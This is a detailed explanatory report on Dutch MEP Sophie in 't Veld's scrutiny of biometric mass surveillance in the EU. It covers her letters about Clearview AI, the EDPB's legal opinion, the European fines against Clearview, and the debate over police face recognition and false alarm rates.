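# Sophie in 't Veld's opposition to biometric mass surveillance in the EU

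## Who Sophie in 't Veld is and what biometric mass surveillance means

Sophie in 't Veld is a Dutch liberal politician who sat in the European Parliament from July 2004 to July 2024, where privacy was one of her main subjects. In 2020 she turned her attention to face recognition, especially the business of Clearview AI, an American company that sold police forces a search engine for faces. Campaigners and members of Parliament use the term "biometric mass surveillance" for monitoring the faces or other bodily traits of everyone in a place, not only those of specific suspects. The evidence for her view of it comes mostly from letters, parliamentary questions, speeches and votes.

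### Twenty years in Parliament

Born in Vollenhove in 1963, in 't Veld entered politics through Democrats 66 (D66), a centrist liberal party. She joined in her twenties and worked for several years in the office of one of the party's members of the European Parliament (MEPs), according to The Irish Times' *The veteran Dutch MEP running for election in Belgium* (2024). She was elected an MEP herself in 2004 and re-elected three times.

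From 2019 to 2024, in 't Veld belonged to Renew Europe, the liberal group, and to LIBE, the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs. The European Parliament's *Sophia IN 'T VELD*, her official page, also lists her as a substitute member of the special committee on artificial intelligence from September 2020 to March 2022. She was Renew Europe's coordinator in LIBE, according to CPDP's *in 't Veld*, a biography from an annual privacy and data protection conference. She was also the liberals' shadow rapporteur, the member who follows a file for a group, on the implementation of the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. A coordinator leads a group's members in a committee and helps decide who speaks and how the group votes, so her conduct on LIBE matters was often partly Renew Europe's too.

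In 't Veld announced on 16 June 2023 that she was leaving D66 for Volt, a party that fields candidates across the EU, according to NL Times' *D66 MEP and party leader Sophie in 't Veld switching to Volt*. The European Parliament lists her as independent from that day and as a Volt member only from 15 May 2024. She told The Irish Times that she had a series of reasons, but the one she spelled out was that D66's leaders kept putting national politics ahead of Europe. She stayed in Renew Europe throughout. She could not stand for Volt's Dutch branch because it required candidates to have been members for three months, so she led the Belgian branch's list instead. The list won no seat, and she left Parliament on 15 July 2024. She now chairs the advisory council of CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation, according to IAPP's *Sophie in 't Veld*.

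In 't Veld had a reputation on privacy before she opposed biometric mass surveillance. In July 2009, the EU was preparing an agreement to give the US Treasury access to records of international bank transfers. She asked the Council, which represents the member states' governments, for its lawyers' opinion on the plan. The Council released only part of the document, arguing that full disclosure would weaken the EU's negotiating position and expose confidential legal advice, so she sued.

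According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Council v In 't Veld* (2014), the lower court let the Council hold back passages that might reveal the EU's aims in the negotiation. The Council could not withhold the rest merely because publication would show that the institutions disagreed about the agreement's legal basis. The Council appealed and lost. In Agence Europe's *Sophie in't Veld wins her case against Council over SWIFT* (2014), In 't Veld called the ruling a great victory and transparency "a prerequisite for a truly democratic Europe". The ruling concerned access to documents, and the bank data agreement had already been in force for years. The legal scholar Elaine Fahey lists two more lawsuits by In 't Veld, one against the European Commission and one against the US Department of Homeland Security.

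Her other large piece of work concerned Pegasus, a program that gives its operator covert access to a phone. Parliament opened an inquiry into such spyware in March 2022, with in 't Veld as rapporteur, the member who drafts the report. On 15 June 2023, the day before she left D66, Parliament adopted the resulting recommendations by 411 votes to 97, with 37 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Spyware* quotes her calling spyware "part of the toolkit of authoritarians who undermine democracies". The adopted text was milder and would let police use spyware in exceptional cases, for a predefined purpose and a limited time. Paulic reported in *Spying on elected representatives and journalists* that when new cases of bugged MEPs came out in February 2024, she attacked the Commission, the Council and the colleagues who had stayed away from the debate.

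This makes it unsurprising that she would object to police searching millions of faces, but it isn't evidence that she did. Spyware targets chosen individuals, while critics of face recognition in public places object that it scans everyone.

### How face recognition works

The software first finds the face in an image, as a phone camera does when it draws a rectangle around someone's head. It then turns the face into a list of numbers, which engineers call a feature vector, an embedding or a template. *Biometric and behavioural mass surveillance in EU member states* (Ragazzi, Kuskonmaz and colleagues, 2021) explains that every later step compares these lists. Two photographs of one person never give exactly the same numbers, so the software scores how close the two lists are, and somebody has to decide what score counts as a match.

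What matters politically is how many templates the software compares.

- **Verification** compares one face with one stored template. A phone that unlocks for its owner does this. The owner takes part willingly, and the data stay on the device.
- **Identification** compares one face with a whole database. The person may have no idea that it is happening. Often the system returns a list of likely candidates with scores, and it need not hold names at all: a shop can use it to spot returning visitors without knowing who they are.

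Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, without their participation. *Show Your Face and AI Tells Who You Are*, an explainer from the campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch, points out that it is unclear how great the distance must be.

Identification is also much more prone to error, because each extra comparison is another chance of a false match. In a trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station, the system wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 200. AlgorithmWatch puts this at 600 false alarms a day, which implies roughly 120,000 faces daily. If ten wanted people walked through the station in a day and the system caught them all, only about one alarm in sixty would be right. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more of the people the police want. These systems have also tended to make more errors on women and people with dark skin. Ragazzi and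 colleagues recount a 2018 test in which the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's software to compare photographs of members of the US Congress with police mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 members, largely people of colour.

Police can identify people in real time, by matching the faces of passers-by against a watchlist, or retrospectively, from stored footage or photographs. Real-time use draws most of the controversy, but retrospective use is far more common. Ragazzi and colleagues counted 11 of the 27 member states where police already used retrospective identification in investigations in 2021, and expected seven more to follow.

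Campaigners make a good case that retrospective identification is harmful, even though it looks like ordinary detective work. With enough stored footage, an authority can reconstruct where someone went and whom they met over weeks or months, and it can pick its target long after the event. Ragazzi and colleagues conclude that retrospective identification has a higher potential for harm than live identification and that the EU should prohibit both. Their terms are inconsistent, though, because elsewhere in the same report they write that forensic use is not remote biometric identification "per se". Anyone who says they oppose "facial recognition" may therefore mean the live kind, both kinds, or something broader.

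### Why campaigners call it mass surveillance

Ragazzi and colleagues define biometric mass surveillance as monitoring, tracking or processing people's biometric and behavioural data indiscriminately, without prior criminal suspicion. The argument for applying the term to a watchlist of, say, fifty suspects is that the software has to make a template of every passer-by's face and compare it with the list. AlgorithmWatch notes that the police usually do not know whether the person they want is in the crowd.

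Facial recognition may deter people from protesting even if the system doesn't keep their data, because those who believe that the authorities can name everyone at a demonstration may stay at home. AlgorithmWatch cites Argentina, where the government threatened to identify demonstrators by their faces and cut their benefits, and few people turned up. One march cannot prove that the threat kept people away, but the government evidently thought it might. Defenders of the technology can argue that a system which immediately discards every non-match has not really watched anybody, and that officers have always scanned crowds for known faces. That argument has some force against the word "surveillance", but much less against the worry about deterrence.

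European politicians had sorted themselves into four camps by 2021, on the account of Ragazzi and colleagues, who wrote for the Greens/EFA group in Parliament, itself a supporter of a ban:

| Position | Who held it |
| --- | --- |
| Active promotion | Some national and local politicians, such as the mayor of Nice |
| Support with safeguards | The European Commission, the member states' governments, the centre-right European People's Party |
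| Moratorium | Parliament, which in January 2021 asked the Commission to consider one |
| Ban | The Greens, a large coalition of campaign groups, and some members of other groups, Renew Europe among them |

The difference between the last two rows is easy to miss in a headline, because "opposition" covers both. Someone who wants a moratorium may accept the technology later, under better rules.

### The law in 2020

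The EU had no law specifically on face recognition when in 't Veld took up the matter, but its general rules were fairly strict on paper.

The highest law here is the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. A law may limit these rights if it respects their essence and the limit is necessary and proportionate.

The GDPR, which ranks below the Charter, governs companies and most public bodies. *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* prohibits processing biometric data to identify a person uniquely, with some exceptions. The first exception is explicit consent, which a crowd in a railway station can hardly give. The legal commentary *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)* explains that a photograph becomes biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow unique identification.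 A holiday picture on a social network is therefore ordinary personal data until someone extracts a template from the face.

A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), covers police and prosecutors. Under Article 8, processing is lawful only if and so far as it is necessary for a police task that the law provides for. Article 10 is stricter for biometric data. As reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 10 Processing of special categories of personal data* (2016), it lets police process such data "only where strictly necessary", with appropriate safeguards, and only on one of a few listed grounds, such as authorisation by EU or national law. A police search of a company's face database therefore falls under the directive, even though the GDPR governs the company that built it.

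The weak point was the word "strictly", which the directive does not define. In 2020 the Court of Justice had not yet explained what Article 10 demanded, so no judgment could settle whether a given police use was lawful. The Court explained it in January 2023, in a Bulgarian case about police records. An authority must show that collecting the data is strictly necessary for specific objectives and that no less intrusive measure would achieve them, according to *CJEU Case C-205/21 / Judgement*, a summary from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA). In November 2024 the Court added that the police must make this assessment themselves, before they collect any data (Wahl, 2024, *ECJ*).

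### What one member can do

An MEP can vote, table amendments, speak, ask questions and write letters, and some of these are much better evidence of what the member thinks than others. An MEP cannot propose an EU law alone or order a police force to stop doing something.

A roll-call vote, in which Parliament records each member's choice by name, is often the hardest evidence of a member's views to interpret, even though it looks the most solid. Members vote on long compromise texts and under pressure from their political group. In 't Veld was lead member on one law in the EU's 2024 migration pact, yet she told The Irish Times that on heart and conscience alone "I would have voted against the whole thing". She thought the pact was ugly but perhaps the last real chance of reform for years. A vote on a single amendment is clearer evidence because it isolates one point.

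The amendments a member drafts or signs show the wording that member wanted in the law, though members usually sign them jointly and propose some mainly to trade away. A rapporteur's report is even less of a personal statement, because the rapporteur has to negotiate it with every other political group.

Speeches are the most direct source for in 't Veld's reasons, but they are short. A coordinator also often speaks on behalf of the group, so it matters whether she was speaking for herself or for Renew Europe.

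Only a committee, a political group or at least 5% of Parliament's members can table an oral question with debate. A single member can submit a written question, within a quota, and the Commission must reply in writing. Members tend to include their premises in written questions, so the wording can reveal a good deal about their views. But a member who asks whether a practice is legal has shown concern about it and has not yet said what should happen if it is legal.

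Letters have no quota and no set form. They can reach bodies outside the formal system of written questions, such as the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. A member can be blunter in a letter than in a question and can demand a particular step, but no parliamentary rule guarantees a reply.

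## Her letters and questions about Clearview AI

In 't Veld took up the case of Clearview AI within days of the first big press report about it, Kashmir Hill's *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It*, which the New York Times published on 18 January 2020. The company had a database of more than three billion pictures from social media and other websites, and over 600 law enforcement agencies were using its app. On 22 January in 't Veld and other Renew Europe members wrote to the European Commission and the EDPB. Six days later she also put a written question to the Commission. The EDPB replied with a legal opinion, and the Commission with little more than a summary of the law.

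### How Clearview works

Clearview's software searches the web and copies every picture in which it detects a face, together with details such as the address of the page. Jasserand (2021) describes the next steps in *Facial Recognition in the Wild*, drawing on a complaint by the Austrian privacy group noyb. The software turns each face into a template of 512 numbers and then into a shorter code that makes searching faster. A police officer uploads a photograph, enters a case number and the type of crime, and gets back the matching pictures with links to the pages they came from. Clearview leaves the officer to check whether the match is right.

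The tool's power comes from the links. Marx and Dahi (2020) point out in *Clearview AI and the GDPR* that they can lead from a face to a name, an employer, political opinions or a dating profile.

Each Clearview search is retrospective identification of a specific target, but the collection is indiscriminate because Clearview makes templates of everyone whose picture it finds. Someone could therefore object to Clearview and still accept police face recognition with a properly regulated database, or even live cameras.

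### The letters of January 2020

Renew Europe (2021) set out the contents of the letters in a press statement, whose web page carries a date a year after they were sent. The members wanted to know:

1. whether any police or intelligence agencies in the EU were using Clearview, and whether Clearview was using images of citizens in the EU;
2. whether such use of a commercial app was consistent with EU data protection and privacy law, and with the EU's agreements with the US on law enforcement cooperation;
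3. whether the Commission and the EDPB would issue a recommendation on Clearview and similar apps.

None of these is a demand for a ban, and in the press statement in 't Veld asked for scrutiny and guidance. The letters were also a joint effort. The EDPB addressed its reply to eight members, listing in 't Veld first and the German liberal Moritz Körner second.

Clearview itself soon answered half of the first question. Matthias Marx, a member of the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, had sent the company a photograph of himself on 20 January and asked what data it held on him. Clearview asked for a government-issued identity document. Marx never replied, but in February the company sent him the results of a search for his face.

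Marx complained to the data protection authority in Hamburg, which told him in March that the GDPR did not apply because Clearview had no branch in the EU and was neither targeting European users nor monitoring people's behaviour there. Marx asked it to look again, and it opened an investigation. Jasserand reports that the authority then decided Clearview did monitor behaviour, because the company stored people's pictures over time and linked them to their online profiles. But it ordered Clearview to delete only the code it had generated for Marx's face.

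### The EDPB's legal opinion

The EDPB (2020) answered on 10 June, four and a half months after the letters. It had little information on who was using Clearview. It knew of press reports that the company had been in contact with police forces and government bodies in several member states, and it noted that police in one member state had publicly acknowledged limited use. It did not name the country, which was probably Sweden. It added that national authorities were responsible for investigating individual cases.

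It was much more helpful on the law. It first explained that, under the Law Enforcement Directive, police may in some circumstances make a template from a photograph and compare it with those in a database, as long as official authorities control the database and a law provides for it. A police mugshot database could qualify.

The EDPB wrote that using Clearview would be "fundamentally different". Officers would give personal data to a private company outside the EU, which would compare the person's face with a "mass and arbitrarily populated database". The EDPB saw three problems with this.

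The EDPB doubted that any EU or national law gave police a legal basis for using a service like Clearview. It concluded that the lawfulness of such use "cannot be ascertained", but did not call it illegal.

A search would also probably fail the test of strict necessity, though the EDPB wrote only "likely". Its reason was that Clearview had collected faces on a mass scale, without limits and without any precise connection between the data and the purpose of the search. This is the most serious of the three objections, because a national parliament could pass a law to supply a legal basis but could not change how Clearview had built its database. The objection also seems to hold however serious the crime. Even if a detective trying to identify an abused child argued that nothing less intrusive would work, that would probably not be enough on the EDPB's reasoning, because the search would still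 run through billions of pictures of people with no link to the case.

Finally, an officer who uploads a suspect's photograph to an American company is sending personal data to the US. The EDPB pointed out that such uploads fell outside both the EU-US Privacy Shield, which dealt with commercial transfers, and the EU-US Umbrella Agreement, which dealt with data shared for law enforcement. Police would have to meet the strict conditions in Article 39 of the directive, which governs their transfers to private recipients outside the EU.

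The EDPB concluded that police use of Clearview would "likely not be consistent with the EU data protection regime". The Next Web's headline, *EU privacy watchdog thinks that Clearview AI is illegal* (2020), went further than the EDPB's letter. The EDPB gave a preliminary view of police use and expressly left Clearview's own conduct under the GDPR to the national authorities. It also said little about intelligence services, because national security falls only partly under EU law.

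The members also did not get the recommendation they had asked about. The EDPB promised to keep working on face recognition and wrote that politicians would have to choose what role a democratic society should give the technology.

Still, in 't Veld and her colleagues had obtained a reasoned opinion from the EDPB when no court had ruled on the question. Jasserand, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, was still using it in November 2021 to explain the legal problems with police use of Clearview. But the opinion supports a narrower position than opposing face recognition as such, because the EDPB accepted that police may sometimes search official databases.

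### The Commission's answer

Johansson (2020), the commissioner for home affairs, replied for the Commission on 17 July. She wrote that the Commission was not aware whether police in the EU used Clearview or whether the app processed Europeans' data. She restated the rules and left national data protection authorities and courts to enforce them. Police must consult those authorities before setting up high-risk systems. She added that the Commission was planning a public debate on remote biometric identification that year.

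Johansson's claim of ignorance is hard to accept as stated. The EDPB had written five weeks earlier that one country's police had acknowledged using the service. In February, according to Marx and Dahi, leaked documents had shown that Clearview had more than 2,200 customers in at least 27 countries. The Commission doesn't supervise police forces, so Johansson may have meant only that no government had informed it. But it could have asked them, and she did not say that it had.

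Her account of the law was also less exact than the EDPB's. In the Hungarian text of the answer, she wrote that police may process biometric data if this is "necessary" for their task and the law authorises it with strict safeguards. She left out "strictly", but strict necessity was the test that the EDPB expected Clearview to fail.

Johansson was answering question E-000507/2020, which was probably in 't Veld's. Parltrack's *169 Written questions of Sophia IN 'T VELD* lists one called "Clearview", dated 28 January 2020, but gives no number. Marx and Dahi quote the same answer in English and name in 't Veld first among the members who had asked, but also name Stelios Kouloglou and Bettina Vollath. Johansson ended with a sentence on international police cooperation, which the Renew Europe members had raised in their letters, and this also suggests that the question was in 't Veld's.

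Other MEPs were also unhappy with the Commission. Marx and Dahi link to a September 2020 Euractiv report about MEPs' fury at the Commission's ambiguity over Clearview. The report is evidence of a dispute in Parliament, but not of what in 't Veld said.

In 't Veld had a long-running concern about the Commission's replies. She asked about unanswered written questions in early January 2020, before the Clearview story broke, and about the quality and timeliness of answers in May 2022. None of her later questions had Clearview in the title, but several were about biometrics. She asked in December 2020 about an American proposal for compulsory face recognition of foreign travellers, in April 2021 about face recognition of migrants landing in Italy, and in June 2022 about direct US access to biometric databases in the EU.

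### Which police forces had used it

Police in at least two member states had used Clearview. Jasserand reports that the Swedish data protection authority fined the country's police about 250,000 euros for processing data unlawfully and failing to assess the risks beforehand. In Finland, the data protection ombudsman reprimanded the National Bureau of Investigation, whose child exploitation unit had used the service for a month, according to Biometric Update's *Proposed facial recognition ban in EU doesn’t go far enough*.

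Both cases involve Europol, the EU's own police agency, where the Commission could have started its inquiries. The Finnish officers had learned of Clearview at a meeting Europol hosted in 2019, and Marx and Dahi report that Swedish police tested it at an operational meeting with Europol.

It is less clear whether the Dutch police used Clearview. In August 2021 BuzzFeed News reported, based on internal Clearview data, that they had run between 51 and 100 searches. Two members of the Dutch parliament, one of them from D66, in 't Veld's party at the time, asked the minister for legal protection to explain. He replied that the police had checked their accounts and asked their digital investigation teams, and had found no sign of use (Van Ginneken, Bouchallikh and Dekker, 2021). He could not rule out that an individual officer had tried the website, or that somebody had posed as an officer. Test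 accounts were offered at a Europol meeting in late 2019, but he had no evidence that Dutch officers had used them.

An earlier government survey of 470 public bodies, which the minister reported to the Tweede Kamer (the lower house), had also found no use of Clearview among the 336 that replied.

The digital rights group Bits of Freedom thinks the Dutch police did use Clearview AI. Its *Clearview* (2024) cites the leaked data and a correction by the government that the group finds suspicious. One minister had said that nobody in the Netherlands did real-time face recognition, but another later called this "too broad" and said only that the police had given no permission for it in public spaces. The leaked data are a better reason for suspicion than the correction, which is weak evidence because Clearview doesn't need live cameras.

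The Dutch government was blunter about the legality of using Clearview than the Commission or the EDPB. The minister wrote that it was incompatible with the law and contrary to fundamental rights.

Clearview said in 2021 that it had never had a contract with any EU customer, according to IAPP's *EU advocacy groups file claims against Clearview AI*. That may well be true even if police officers in the EU used its software, because a free test account doesn't require a contract.

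### Fines that Clearview has resisted

Campaigners in five countries then went after the company itself. On 27 May 2021 Privacy International, noyb and groups in Italy and Greece filed coordinated complaints with national authorities. They argued that Clearview had no lawful basis for collecting the pictures at all. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* gives the results:

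| Country | What the authority decided |
| --- | --- |
| France | An order to stop and delete data in December 2021, a €20 million fine in October 2022 and another €5.2 million in May 2023 for failing to comply |
| Italy | A €20 million fine in February 2022 |
| United Kingdom | A fine of about £7.55 million and an order to delete data in May 2022 |
| Greece | A €20 million fine and an order to delete data in July 2022 |
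| Austria | A finding in May 2023 that the processing was illegal, but no fine |

The largest fine came from the Dutch data regulator, which fined Clearview 30.5 million euros in September 2024 and threatened further penalties of more than 5 million if the violations continued. According to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*, the regulator found that Clearview had no legal basis for processing the data, had not properly informed people and had ignored two requests for access. The regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, also wanted to hold the company's managers personally liable.

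Wolfsen accepted that police may use face recognition in exceptional cases if they run the software and the database themselves. The EDPB took much the same position in its reply to in 't Veld, but that doesn't show that her letter led to the fine. The EDPB's opinion was about police and the Law Enforcement Directive, whereas the Dutch authority fined Clearview under the GDPR more than four years later. The tip about Clearview that Bits of Freedom sent the authority in April 2023 is a more plausible influence, though the group doesn't claim that the tip prompted the fine.

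Clearview's chief legal officer called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable, arguing that the company has no premises or customers in the EU. He may be right about enforcement. In *60 miliard tváří*, Vlačihová puts the total European fines at about 107 million euros and judges that Europe regulates but does not enforce. By May 2025 the database held more than 60 billion images, about twenty times as many as when in 't Veld wrote her letters. The AI Act now bans untargeted scraping of faces to build such databases, but this does little to solve the problem of enforcing EU law against an American company.

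The dispute has gone furthest in the courts of the UK, which has left the EU but kept its own version of the GDPR. A tribunal quashed the British fine in October 2023. In October 2025 a higher tribunal largely sided with the regulator, finding that British law applied because Clearview's processing related to the monitoring of behaviour. Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal began a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026.

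Clearview denies that it monitors anyone's behaviour or that its processing is related to its clients' monitoring. According to Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, it also argues that the law does not cover processing done as part of its services to foreign states. Privacy International, which intervened against Clearview, replied that only governments can claim such immunity, and that Clearview must lose if the court finds that the company itself monitors people. After Marx's complaint, the Hamburg authority changed its mind on essentially the same question of whether Clearview itself monitors people.

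Burt (2026) reported in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview argues the order to delete data could end its business. Its chief executive said in 2022 that the company could not tell which people in its database lived in France. If it cannot identify British residents either, it may have to delete far more than their pictures to comply.

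## Her speeches and statements, and the arguments they make

In 't Veld's fullest known statement on face recognition is a few sentences she gave the press on 22 January 2020, the day the Clearview letters went out. She asked for scrutiny and welcomed a pause, and she is not known to have called for a full ban later. Her reasons are clearer in what she said years earlier about fingerprints and intelligence agencies.

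### The statement of January 2020

In 't Veld said in the Renew Europe press release that "we want to wholeheartedly embrace new technologies in Europe", while always taking into account their effect on people and society. For that reason she welcomed the "reflection pause" on facial recognition that the Commission was considering. But she said technology would keep developing in the meantime. She called Clearview "far-reaching and invasive" and said police and intelligence use of such tools "must be very carefully scrutinised".

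In 't Veld asked for scrutiny and welcomed a pause that someone else had proposed. Scrutiny is a weaker demand than a pause or a ban, because police can keep using a technology while it is under scrutiny.

The pause would still have been a serious restriction. Rankin (2020), in *European parliament says it will not use facial recognition tech*, reported two weeks later that the Commission would probably soon announce a temporary ban, but it never did. The article was mainly about Parliament's own embarrassment over an intranet page that had suggested using face recognition in security services for MEPs. After an outcry, Parliament insisted that it had no such plans.

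Moritz Körner, her German co-signatory, made the toughest statement in the press release, that police use of indiscriminate facial recognition "must be prevented". He also argued most directly from fundamental rights, saying that privacy is a cornerstone of democracy and that groundless surveillance violates EU law, so the police may not conduct it. In the unsigned part of the release, the group warned of technology that "readily identifies everyone in the street" and of an enormous threat to fundamental rights. In 't Veld presumably agreed, since she coordinated the group's work in LIBE.

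### Few speeches on biometrics

In 't Veld spoke often in plenary, but hardly ever in debates about biometrics. Parltrack's *155 Plenary speeches of Sophia IN 'T VELD* lists her contributions from 2019 to April 2024. No title mentions face recognition or artificial intelligence, while a dozen concern spyware or wiretapping. The most closely related debate was on the migration pact in April 2024. The pact included new rules for Eurodac, the EU's fingerprint database for asylum seekers, and for police searches of it. She was lead member on another law in the package, so she had reason to speak regardless of her views on Eurodac. Titles give only the subject of a debate, and she may have brought up face recognition in one on another subject, such as contact-tracing apps or police brutality.

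There is a similar gap outside plenary. In September 2020 LIBE held a hearing on a plan to let police forces search each other's facial images. Statewatch's *MEPs raise concerns on EU plans for police facial recognition database* reports that members worried about abuse and false matches, but does not name in 't Veld among them. Her author profile on the debate website about:intel lists privacy and fundamental rights among her priorities, but she is not one of the five contributors to the site's *Automated Video-Surveillance*, a debate on whether to ban the technology.

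Renew Europe came to support a ban on face recognition in public crowds in September 2022. Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public* quotes the group's spokesman, the Romanian MEP Dragoș Tudorache, as saying that Europeans should be "free of the risks of mass surveillance". In *AI Act*, another Renew member, Karen Melchior, describes her fight to close loopholes in the Commission's proposed ban. In 't Veld may have helped to persuade the group. No known statement from her shows this, but one could still turn up in a Dutch interview or in something she has said since leaving Parliament.

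### Fingerprints and innocent citizens

In 't Veld came closest to arguing against biometric mass surveillance in a dispute about Dutch passports. From 2009 the Netherlands required fingerprints for passports and identity cards and stored four prints per person. In February 2011 she said the government was treating innocent citizens as potential criminals, according to a paraphrase by IAPP (2011). She also said the Dutch practice intruded on privacy much more than the practices of other member states. Her complaint led the Commission to investigate whether the Dutch practice broke EU data protection rules.

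Her argument, with the unstated premise filled in, is roughly this:

1. A government should not treat innocent people as potential criminals.
2. It does so when it stores everyone's fingerprints in a database that investigators can use.
3. So it should not store them.

Biometric Update's *European high court to examine use of biometric passports* reports that the Dutch authorities later suspended the storage, though it's not clear that her complaint contributed to this. In April 2012 she and five other liberals put an oral question to the Commission about biometric passports. She spoke for the liberal group in the debate, but the European Parliament's minutes, *Biometric passports (debate)* (2012), give only the speakers' names.

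The argument about fingerprints also applies very well to Clearview's use of faces, because the company makes templates from billions of pictures, mostly of people nobody suspects of anything. It applies less well to live cameras. A camera system that deletes every non-match within a second stores nothing about innocent people, so the argument covers it only if checking a face against a watchlist also treats that person as a suspect. Many campaigners believe it does, and In 't Veld may too, but she is not known to have said so.

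### Oversight before powers

In interviews in 2013 about police and intelligence agencies, she also argued for democratic oversight. In May she told EBX News that she wanted Europol to become "a fully-fledged European police force", but only with the normal rules on transparency, due process and democratic oversight. She was also angry that a foreign government could keep a document from MEPs simply by asking for secrecy, and said there was "no political oversight".

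In November, a few months after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, in 't Veld told EBX News (2013) that an EU intelligence agency was "probably a good idea – eventually", but that oversight had to come first. In the same interview she called for ending, or at least suspending, an agreement with the US, apparently the one on bank data.

Her reasoning is that the state may have intrusive powers only if elected politicians can check how it uses them. If they cannot, oversight has to come first. This reasoning applies to Clearview because, according to the 2020 press release, there was no transparency about the company or its algorithm.

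The argument that it is wrong to treat innocent people as suspects may rule out watchlist cameras however well a parliament supervises them, but the argument about lack of oversight would allow police to use them once that oversight is in place. The 2020 statement calls for scrutiny and guidance, so it is much closer to the oversight argument.

In 't Veld and her colleagues asked the EDPB whether use of Clearview was lawful, but they did not argue that police need a specific legal basis before using such a tool. The EDPB raised doubts about the legal basis in its reply.

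### The case for exceptions

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, made the main case against a complete ban on 10 May 2021, in reply to a letter from 40 MEPs. Von der Leyen (2021) agreed that mass surveillance could have a chilling effect on democracy, and that unconditional use of remote biometric identification could give people "a feeling of constant surveillance". But she thought the technology could greatly help to find missing children or stop an imminent terrorist attack.

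The Commission had therefore proposed to prohibit police from using real-time identification in public places, with exceptions for three purposes:

- making targeted searches for people who may be victims of crime, such as missing children;
- responding to a threatened terrorist attack;
- finding the perpetrators of serious crimes on a list in EU law.

Even then, the use would have to be strictly necessary, limited in time and place, allowed by national law, and approved by a court or an independent authority. In 't Veld had set similar conditions for a European police force in 2013, so someone who agreed only with her argument about oversight could accept von der Leyen's plan, at least if the checks worked in practice.

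The Dutch government went further in defending exceptions. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, had called for a general ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces. In *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2021), a letter to the Dutch parliament, three ministers said they shared the regulators' worries but rejected absolute bans. One of the three, Kajsa Ollongren, belonged to D66, in 't Veld's party at the time.

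The ministers argued that the law normally lets a government limit a right if the limit is necessary and proportionate and no milder measure would do. Absolute prohibitions, such as the one on torture, are rare. The ministers preferred a "nee-tenzij" ("no, unless") rule, which forbids a practice but lets the legislature make exceptions for weighty reasons.

They were right that privacy is not an absolute right, but a parliament can weigh the competing interests once and pass a ban because it decides that exceptions would do more harm than good. Whether it should depends on how useful the exceptions are and how well the police would keep to them.

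Another Dutch publication, *Beter beschermd tegen biometrie* (2021), called for a legal ban on using biometric data to identify people in public space. The article appeared on the website of the Rathenau Instituut, a research institute that advises the Dutch parliament on technology. It mainly concerns uses outside criminal investigation, such as access control, so it does not directly address the ministers' arguments about policing.

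### Breyer's answer and the false alarms

Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party MEP in the Greens/EFA group, had received von der Leyen's letter and was not persuaded. In his press release *AI proposal*, he argued that with false positives of up to 99%, nobody could call face recognition a "targeted search". He also complained that von der Leyen had given no example of it working. Since thousands of people are wanted for serious crimes at any time, he expected the exceptions to justify permanent surveillance everywhere.

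The 99% figure makes sense as the share of alarms that are false, which can be very high even when the software rarely makes a mistake. It sounds absurd if taken as the share of innocent people the software flags.

Suppose 100,000 people walk through a station in a day and ten of them are wanted. The software detects 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The police get nine correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so roughly 92% of the alarms are false. If they are looking for one missing child instead of ten suspects, about 99% are false.

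If the software improved and wrongly flagged only 0.001% of passers-by, there would still be nine correct alarms but only about one false one. An officer could easily check ten alarms in a day, so Breyer's objection would be much weaker.

False matches can become a problem again if the watchlist grows. Suppose the software achieved that 0.001% error rate with only ten names on the list. With 10,000 names, it would make a thousand times as many comparisons for each passer-by and, if the errors are independent, wrongly flag about 1% of them, or 1,000 people a day. So Breyer's points about accuracy and about thousands of suspects are connected. Accurate software may make it reasonable to search for one child but not for everyone with an arrest warrant.

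Image quality also affects how accurate facial recognition is. The legal scholar Niovi Vavoula, writing on about:intel, cites American tests in which software missed the right person in 0.15% of searches of good police mugshots but in 4% when the pictures came from mixed sources. Old photographs also raise the risk of a false match. Station cameras film people in poor light and with their heads turned, so tests on mugshots probably overstate how accurate the software would be there.

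### Objections that accuracy does not answer

In 't Veld is not known to have argued from error rates, and more accurate software would not answer either of her arguments. It also would not resolve the EDPB's doubts about the legal basis, although a parliament could do that by passing a law. In 2024 a Dutch motion asked the government to find uses of face recognition that the law did not explicitly allow, and then either provide a legal basis for them or end them. Someone who objects only to the missing legal basis has to accept either outcome. The government shared the concerns behind the motion and agreed that clear legal rules and oversight were necessary, according to *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2024).

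Legislation does not answer the objection that biometric surveillance ends anonymity. In *EU Anti-Racism Action Plan* (2021), Tineke Strik, a Dutch Green who sat on the European Parliament's civil liberties committee (LIBE) with in 't Veld, compared face recognition in public to police asking every person on the street for identification. A group of 53 organisations argued in AlgorithmWatch's open letter, *Members of the European Parliament could protect us from biometric surveillance*, that remote identification "destroys the possibility of anonymity in public". Perfect software would make this worse, because nobody could hope that the camera had missed them.

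The same objection applies to von der Leyen's exceptions, because the software has to check every face on camera to find one child. Xabier Lareo of the EDPS said the limited exemptions "still imply mass surveillance", according to Biometric Update. Defenders can reply that a one-day search on a judge's order is much less intrusive than a permanent one, and that parents of a missing child would think it well worth it. That reply is strong for a single search, but the police need the cameras in place beforehand.

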